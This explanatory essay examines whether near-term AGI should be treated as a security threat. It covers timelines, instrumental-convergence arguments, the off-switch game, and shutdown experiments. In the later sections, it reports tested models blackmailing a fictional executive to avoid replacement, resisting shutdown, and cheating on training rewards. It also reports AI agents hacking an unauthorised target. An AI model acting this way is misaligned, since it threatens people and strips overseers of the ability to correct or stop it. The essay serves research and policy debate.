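# AI self-preservation, cyberattack and weapons misuse as reasons to treat near-term AGI as a security threat

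## What does it mean to call near-term AGI a security threat?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they set the threshold differently. Some researchers, strategists and officials argue that governments should handle such AI, and the systems leading up to it, roughly as they handle hostile states, terrorism or the spread of nuclear weapons. They give three reasons. AI systems may act to keep themselves running when the people in charge want to stop them. People may use AI for cyberattacks on a scale that few attackers can manage today. People may also use it to help build weapons that kill very large numbers, especially biological weapons.

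Today's concern is with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model alone takes in text or images and produces an answer. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and letting it take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. With the right tools, an agent can try to break into a network as well as describe how to do it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, regards today's agents as practice for AGI, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also says that these agents do not go on learning after training, lose track of long tasks and still make elementary mistakes in logic.

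### Adversary, weapon, adviser

Security analysts usually judge a threat by capability and intent. France has the weapons to destroy London, but Londoners don't generally worry about this because France has no intention of doing so. A small terrorist cell may want to cause such destruction but lack the means. Analysts developed this test for states and armed groups, and it fits some of the three AI concerns better than others.

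The term "security threat" fits cyberattack best. A person supplies the intent and the AI system supplies the capability, either as a weapon or, increasingly, as the operator. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies in which the attacker gave chatbots tasks and left them to work out the steps in between. In weapons development, the AI system acts as an adviser. The person still has to supply the intent, laboratory, materials and manual skill, so an analyst has to ask how much the advice adds to what that person could already do. Self-preservation differs from both because the AI system itself is the adversary, and no human enemy need exist.

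Cyberattack and weapons development are both cases of misuse, meaning harm that a person directs an AI system to do. Self-preservation belongs under loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct a system. The two call for different remedies. Against misuse, a company can screen customers and ban accounts, and a state can prosecute or deter offenders. These measures don't help if the system causing trouble is in the developer's own data centre and only the developer's staff use it, and it is unclear how a state could deter software.

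Real cases can fall between misuse and loss of control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into another company, Hugging Face. People had set the hacking task, but nobody had authorised that target. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can involve both, because the thief means to misuse the model and may then fail to control it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats such theft by a foreign actor as a separate scenario.

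A security analyst can treat an AI system as if it had intent when it reliably steers towards some outcome and finds another route if somebody blocks the first. Its behaviour is then predictable in the way an opponent's is, whether or not it has feelings or wishes. Wasil and colleagues similarly assume that the most powerful systems could become agents with goals and an internal model of the world, and that developers may be unable to control which goals those are.

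Paul Christiano, who used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives a more mundane account in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that because training rewards high scores, it produces models that pursue them, increasingly by cheating and deception. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. On this view, the nearest thing to hostile intent is a by-product of ordinary training. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But he also says it didn't involve treating humans as obstacles to overcome or any ambition to take over completely, and both matter a great deal in judging intent.

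Intent is also harder to observe in a model than in a foreign government, whose speeches, doctrine, history and intercepted messages analysts can study. With a model, they have its behaviour in tests and whatever reasoning it writes down. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the system can recognise a test, and the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. One response is to ignore intent and plan on capability alone, as armed forces often do with rivals, but then every powerful model counts as a threat, including those that behave well.

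### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case for a security response looks like this:

1. AI systems at or near the level of AGI may arrive within years.
2. Such systems may resist human control, or people may misuse them.
3. The harm could reach a scale that concerns a state, comparable to a war, a pandemic or the failure of national infrastructure.
4. Companies, markets and ordinary law would not prevent that harm in time.
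5. So governments should use security instruments: intelligence gathering, secrecy rules, export controls, inspectors inside companies, emergency powers and, at the far end, force.

The claims about when AGI will arrive, and about resistance or misuse, are empirical. Forecasts of dates can be right or wrong, and experiments and incidents provide evidence about how systems and their users behave. The claim about scale is partly empirical, because how many people an attack could kill is a matter of fact, but it also involves a judgement about how many deaths would make the problem more than a police matter. The claim about companies and law is a prediction about institutions that is hard to test, because it concerns what would happen if governments held back. The conclusion is a judgement about what states ought to do, which evidence about AI cannot settle alone.

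Wasil and colleagues list five assumptions, among them that AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research, and that methods of control could fall behind. They claim only that these assumptions are plausible, and argue that the risks are worth preparing for if even some of them are true. That seems right for most of their recommendations. Regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff and emergency drills cost little, and a modest chance of disaster justifies them. It would not obviously justify seizing a company or halting an industry. How probable the danger has to be depends on how drastic the response is, and people who argue about "the AI threat" in general tend to overlook this.

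Some security thinking deliberately sets aside how likely a threat is. Under the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, US vice president at the time of the September 11 attacks, a government had to act even on a remote risk if the consequences were grave enough. In September 2026, the reporters David Sanger and Dustin Volz cited alongside it an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an alignment scientist at Anthropic, that the risk of mass extinction over the next decade is above 10 percent. They added that nobody can know whether he is right. A worse problem for the doctrine than uncertain numbers is that it gives no guidance when two grave risks call for opposite responses. Asked whether AI might lead to human extinction, President Trump told a reporter that he had no such concern, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". That is also a security argument based on the power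 of coming AI systems, but it recommends going faster.

The standard argument against leaving companies to manage the danger themselves is that competition pushes them to take risks. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a developer doubts its own safeguards but uses the system anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will get there first. Later events give this argument some support. Sanger and Volz report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown and that the heads of rival firms backed him, which is hard to explain if each firm could comfortably slow down alone. Companies do catch some misuse, however. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic banned the accounts of a hacking group that had targeted about 50 organisations. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis, no sceptic about AGI, has said that "wrong regulation is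 worse than no regulation". His objection is to the remedy, since a state can respond to a real danger and make things worse. Scholars use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival and so winning acceptance for measures outside ordinary politics.

### How near is "near-term"?

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of AGI range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Different definitions of AGI seem to explain part of this range, though some real disagreement remains.

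The AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, is at the early end of the range of AGI forecasts. Its forecasters divide progress toward AGI into milestones. One of these, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved executive director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

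In August the AI Futures Project set out a simple model behind such dates. In it, uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 today as something like a lower bound, based on one experiment with programmers. Starting from that value, with the other estimates unchanged, moves the date to spring 2030. The group also announced in August that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not predictions of what will happen if governments or companies step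 in. It admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point.

In November the group moved its forecast dates earlier. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is narrower than AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good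 as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects automated research to make AGI arrive sooner.

This is only one report, and outsiders cannot check its most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risks of AI seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messy. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the fast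 forecasts imply. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data, while METR's finding is about Anthropic. The two sides are therefore using different measures from different companies, and both could be reading their own evidence correctly.

The late end of the range comes from a survey conducted in April and May and reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its demanding definition of AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance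 by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by their 25 percent gives about a one in five chance by 2039. That is much later than 2027, but defence ministries plan for less likely events over longer periods.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fall in between. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Both dates had moved two years later over the preceding year. The site's definition of AGI includes general robotic ability, which lags behind other abilities, and a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to tell that it is a machine. 80,000 Hours finds the definition too strict because it includes robotics and too lax because it leaves out long projects and new scientific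 ideas. Hassabis, who defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, said in October 2026 that he expects it in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments to pay attention.

Forecasters' track records give some support to the earlier half of this range. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two firms passed $100 billion by July. Experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect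 on employment or economic output by now. Underestimating progress in test scores and revenue does not show that a forecaster is also underestimating how soon AI could replace every kind of office worker. It is reasonable to plan for AGI within years. Arrival in 2027 is possible, but the case for it rests heavily on evidence the public cannot see.

### Whether the argument needs AGI

In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, while 52.4 percent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports these figures and adds that most respondents saw the major risks in how people would use the technology and in its effects on society. If experts cannot agree on whether AGI has arrived, a government would be unwise to wait for it before acting,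 and for some of the dangers it does not need to wait.

Cyberattack is the clearest case of a threat that doesn't depend on a system being AGI. The hacking group whose accounts Anthropic banned had a lead agent dividing the work among sub-agents, and in one month they found more than a dozen unknown flaws in network equipment, according to The Straits Times. A system could fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because it is mediocre at tax accounting and still do this kind of hacking. The case for weapons is less settled. The same article cites the research organisation RAND, which said in 2025 that turning a chatbot's knowledge into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work. The threat depends on whether a model can close that gap for someone who has the intent, which it might do long before it could match professionals across the economy.

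Of the three threats, the one from self-preservation depends most on when AGI arrives. A misbehaving system that people can switch off at will is a nuisance, whatever its tendencies. To threaten a state, it would have to withstand, for weeks or months, the efforts of capable people to stop it. That would take planning, hacking, persuasion and access to computing power all at once, a combination much closer to general ability than anything a criminal needs from a hacking tool.

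## Why would an AI system try to keep itself running?

Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants, but software has no such history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an AI system could in principle have no aim except to count the grains of sand on one island. Such a system could place no value on its own survival. The usual argument that it would resist shutdown anyway is that it couldn't keep counting if it were shut down.

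Suppose someone is about to switch the system off when it has counted half the sand. Once it is off, it can't count the rest. If the system can foresee this and picks whichever action leads to the most counting, it will pick one that keeps it running. Survival is then an instrumental goal, meaning a goal the system pursues because it helps with another goal.

Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a chess-playing robot would resist this, because it can't play chess while unplugged. In a 2016 post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro reported that audiences of adults had shouted at him over the argument, but that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the one-sentence version to friends.

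Bostrom generalised the point in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He includes self-preservation among these goals, along with acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. *Instrumental Convergence*, a recent restatement on the book companion website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel.

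The argument holds only if the goal extends into the future, the system can contribute to it later, and the system recognises that shutdown would prevent this. People often leave out these conditions. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has almost no reason to avoid shutdown. Omohundro also meant his "drives" as tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them, so designers can in principle remove them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most people file them.

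"Self" also means something slightly different for software than for a person. Software can run as many identical copies, so losing one may matter little if another carries on with the same goal. Bostrom therefore thinks a software agent would put keeping its goals unchanged ahead of preserving any particular copy. On this view, a system might accept a routine restart but resist retraining. That would be a problem for developers, who use retraining to correct a model that has picked up the wrong goal.

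### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals but did not measure how wide it was. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this range mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the optimal policy collects the most reward.

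A simple example shows why an optimal agent would often avoid shutdown. The agent starts at a junction from which it can reach one shutdown state or any of n other end states, and it stays forever in the one it reaches. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the end state's reward matters. The rewards of the n + 1 end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the optimal policy avoids it with probability n/(n + 1). The probability of avoiding shutdown is 50 percent with one alternative, 90 percent with nine and 99.9 percent with 999.

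The theorem itself doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any assignment of rewards to states can be reshuffled in various ways. Whenever a reshuffling makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another end state gives a reshuffling in which shutdown is no longer best. So at least half of the reshufflings favour ending up somewhere else, which is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions do. In their Pac-Man example, if the rules of movement stay fixed and the rewards vary, the optimal policy usually avoids immediate death, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's normal score.

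"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to settle has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Avoiding shutdown keeps choices open, so it is a way of seeking power in this sense.

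The assumptions are strong. The agent behaves optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments, and it sees the full state of a finite world. The result about shutdown uses long-run average reward, which a temporary loss of reward from resisting doesn't affect. "Most" means that every reshuffling of the rewards is counted equally, although developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense.

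### What the critics dispute

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. A robot whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and acquire resources first. In the small case above, suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, there are nine alternatives to shutdown, and resisting shutdown brings a permanent 0.5 reduction in the agent's eventual reward. The probability that resisting is worthwhile then falls from 90 percent to about 40 percent.

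Gallow then grants Bostrom the assumption that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that in a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. But he also finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He denies that the third amounts to self-preservation. For example, if a safe option ended the game while Russian roulette offered survivors another round of choices, an agent with random desires would tend to play roulette.

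The roulette case works because the safe option ends all further choice. In an ordinary shutdown case, by contrast, a system that stays on usually has more choices ahead of it, so the bias Gallow describes and the theorem of Turner and colleagues both favour staying on. Gallow also concedes that an agent inclined to keep its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change them. His case is much stronger against his main target, Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome, because making an act somewhat more likely falls far short of making it likely.

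The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the method of counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, each of them harmless, such as counting sheep. If there are 91 end states in Dreamland and nine elsewhere, the agent would go to Dreamland 91 percent of the time under the calculation used for the small case. Perhaps real agents would go there, in which case developers have an easy fix. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to how it would treat shutdown.

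This seems a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast, because the answer depends on how the modeller divides up the world. It is a much smaller problem for Omohundro's original argument. The chess robot would refuse to enter Dreamland for the same reason it avoids being switched off, which is that it could not play chess.

Thorstad's other objection to the theorem is that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on reshuffled versions of them. The reshuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them instead. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This disagreement can't be settled mathematically because it depends on what training actually produces.

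An agent that values power may still refuse to do some things to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that a wide range of agents would do this. He adds that resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, and doesn't show that a system would try to.

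That is right about takeover, but people also rely on shutdown to correct ordinary mistakes, so a system that resisted it would be harder to correct even if it had no larger ambition. Tarsney (2025) formalises the same ideas in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

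### The off-switch game

If a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, designers might try giving it a goal it is unsure about. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking the person, propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

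Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which. If the robot turns itself off, the result is worth 0. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains by leaving the off switch alone because the person's decision reflects information the robot doesn't have.

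But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This exceeds the 2 from acting at once only when e is below 0.4, which is the probability that the action is bad. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, waiting beats acting at once only when e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good will wait only for someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time.

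Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tension in a more forgiving model, in which the person errs mainly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the result that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

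Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what anyone wants is useless. The model also has an acknowledged gap, because it assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot could learn about the objective in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

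As systems become more capable, they are likely to become surer of their plans, and people are likely to find those plans harder to judge. Both changes weaken a system's reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot whose confidence is justified serves the person better by ignoring the switch. The danger comes from a robot whose confidence is misplaced, and the person at the switch may be unable to tell the two apart. This also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person. If it cares only about finishing its own task, a person's decision to switch it off gives it no reason to reconsider its plan.

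### Do language models have goals to protect?

Thorstad notes that many versions of the instrumental argument assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, which may not be true. Nobody programs a language model with a table of rewards for every state of the world, and a model can take up a goal in one conversation and drop it in the next. Gallow asks why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, though he sets the question aside for the sake of argument.

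A system can have a reason to keep itself running even if its goal lasts only as long as its task. Shutting down an agent midway through a week's work would stop it from finishing, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build agents that can work for a week. I think this argument succeeds, but its conclusion is fairly modest. A goal that expires with the task gives a system a reason to avoid interruption until then, but no reason to secure computers and allies for the following year, which is closer to what a threat to a state would require.

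Thorstad also argues that language models understand people too well to pursue a goal in the monstrous way that older thought experiments imagined. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that this would cause needless harm. This is decent evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it doesn't show that the model would act on that understanding. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a system could understand the objection to a plan and still carry it out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why one shouldn't break into other companies, so a chat reply is also weak evidence of how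 a model would behave in a long task with tools.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

A system might also avoid shutdown without working out that survival serves its goals, most simply because someone told it to. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an Aspen Strategy Group paper for security specialists, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes that an operator could, for ideological reasons, give a system the explicit goal of preserving itself, since some groups openly hope that AI will replace humanity. This misuse could lead to loss of control. A careless operator could give an agent some of the same motivation to avoid shutdown by telling it to finish a job whatever happens.

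An AI system might also try to keep itself running by imitating what it has read. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about people who fight to stay alive and some of it about fictional machines that do the same. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a digital mind copied in detail from a human brain might inherit human motives, though he urged caution about assuming this even for such a close copy. A model trained on text is a much looser copy, but it could still act like a character who fears death, even if it had no long-term plan that survival would help.

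Training could also lead an AI system to try to keep itself running. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour led to a high score. If an attempt that stops early scores nothing, training strengthens habits that get past interruptions, whether a program crashes or a person tells the model to stop. Training can also turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. He objects that this system was very simple and that any current language model could explain the mistake. But Christiano observes that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly, which suggests that understanding the task better doesn't reliably remove the habit.

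Bengio's argument combines several of these routes. He argues that an autonomous agent trying to maximize its chance of achieving almost any long-term goal will need to preserve itself, even if nobody told it to. He also worries that systems trained to maximize reward might eventually take over the mechanism that delivers it. Because some people would want to turn off a dangerous system, a superintelligent one trying to survive would benefit from copying itself to many computers and influencing people through persuasion, threats and cyberattacks. Once robots could do the work it depended on people for, it would benefit from eliminating humanity.

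The early steps follow fairly directly from the instrumental argument. The last one requires a system that ranks survival above almost everything else, has no easier way to be safe, and can win. Bengio argues that a catastrophe of this size calls for precaution if it is plausible, though he doesn't claim it is likely, and he draws far-reaching policy conclusions from this. Robert Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, is more optimistic about engineering and argues that a properly designed form of self-preservation need not endanger people. A warehouse robot that steers away from stairs, for example, is preserving itself harmlessly.

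Experiments on shutdown can help to distinguish these routes to self-preservation, which call for different remedies. A system that avoids shutdown to complete its task should stop resisting once the task is finished, or once it learns that another copy will complete the work. One that imitates frightened characters might resist even with no task at stake, and more often when the situation reads like a story. A system with a habit learned in training should tend to get around obstacles in general, including shutdown. A developer could delete an explicit instruction that causes resistance, and might weaken a trained habit by rewarding models for stopping when told to. Resistance would be much harder to remove if a capable system worked it out afresh from each new goal people gave it.

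## Do today's AI systems resist being shut down?

Several leading models resisted being shut down in laboratory tests in 2025. Some threatened a fictional manager who was about to replace them, and others bypassed a program that was about to turn off the computer they were working on. Researchers disagree about why. Changing a sentence or two of the instructions often ended the behaviour. Models have also become good at noticing when they are being tested, which makes the better behaviour that developers report in late 2026 harder to interpret.

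### The blackmail test

The result that caused the most alarm came from the system card Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a blog post from the following week, quotes the set-up of one test. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails to read. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

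Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that it didn't. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. When testers allowed more options, the model tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

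Lynch, Wright and colleagues then tried a similar scenario on 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study published by Anthropic. The model controlled a company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. Models from five companies resorted to blackmail in most runs, so the behaviour wasn't specific to one company's training. The rate was 96 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

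The misbehaviour almost disappeared in comparison runs where nobody planned to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's plans, so the compromising emails alone didn't explain the blackmail. In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test.

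That gap is alarming if believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail. But the researchers didn't assign that belief at random. They grouped the runs by whether the model called the scenario real, and whatever led it to do so may also have made blackmail more likely.

### How the wording changed the results

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested 13 leading models in a simpler scenario that gave them nobody to threaten. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the test in detail. The researchers asked each model to solve a list of maths problems and to request each new problem after finishing the last. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would start a program that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

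The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to treat the shutdown as anything but an interruption. His point is fair, since a person told to finish some paperwork might also stop the office computer from restarting.

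When the researchers then told the models in the user's message to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When they added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate dropped to 2 percent only when they wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

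Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. The system prompt is a block of text where developers put standing instructions, and models are supposed to rank it above whatever the user writes. If the models were sensibly weighing one instruction against another, the instruction should have worked better in the system prompt.

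Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what the researchers wanted. In their 2025 follow-up, which Thorstad also describes, they told three leading models that complying meant carrying on to the next task and letting the shutdown happen. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the operators were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

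The second change is more informative. A system that wanted to survive should resist harder when it learns that its operators are about to erase it permanently. The models may have taken the explanation as a sign that the shutdown was legitimate, or the promise of a better replacement may have reassured them about the work. In either case, they were responding to something other than the threat to themselves.

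Confusion doesn't explain everything, however. Grok 4 resisted in two runs out of three even after the researchers had told it that shutdown should go ahead at the expense of the task, which left little obvious room for confusion. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading systems, in some situations, and can be difficult to remove.

Thorstad accepts that much but considers it only weak evidence for the larger fear that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. This was one study of one task, and nothing in the test could cause significant harm. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already regarded as unusually risky, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's version of the test.

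Thorstad's complaint about Grok 4 holds only for the tests run after the researchers added the instruction to comply. Before that, all three of the most capable models resisted almost every time. Clearer instructions worked in the laboratory, but this is less reassuring in practice because someone has to have written them. An operator trying to stop an agent in an emergency may be relying on instructions that a colleague wrote months earlier without considering shutdown. He grants that developers should make shutdown requests clear and explain them, especially where a catastrophe could result.

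### Survival, task, role or muddle

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, objected to how their field interprets such results. They compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers believed their animals were producing sentences, but later analysis suggested that much of the signing imitated the trainers or responded to their prompting. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in the AI research: striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, little theory about what would count as scheming, and a readiness to describe behaviour in terms of human motives.

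Their criticism applies strongly to retellings of the blackmail test, which usually leave out that Anthropic had closed off every other way for the model to avoid replacement. It applies less well to the shutdown experiments, where Palisade and DeepMind varied the instructions and measured what happened. A security official might also point out that a threatening email is harmful whatever caused the model to write it, but predicting whether the next model will do the same in a different situation requires knowing why this one did.

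A wish to survive, or something that works like one, fits the 84 percent figure for Claude Opus 4 best. The model tried to avoid being replaced even when its replacement shared its values and so posed no obvious danger to its goals. But the instruction to consider its long-term goals may have prompted it to think of itself as having a future to protect, and the DeepMind result is strong evidence against a wish to survive as a general explanation.

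An inclination to finish the job explains the maths test much better. It accounts for the high rates when the models had a task and no other guidance, and for the sharp drop when the researchers told them that shutdown came first. The instrumental argument predicts this weaker kind of self-preservation in systems whose goals last only as long as the task. The inclination is a poorer explanation for blackmail, because a replacement could presumably have done the company's work just as well.

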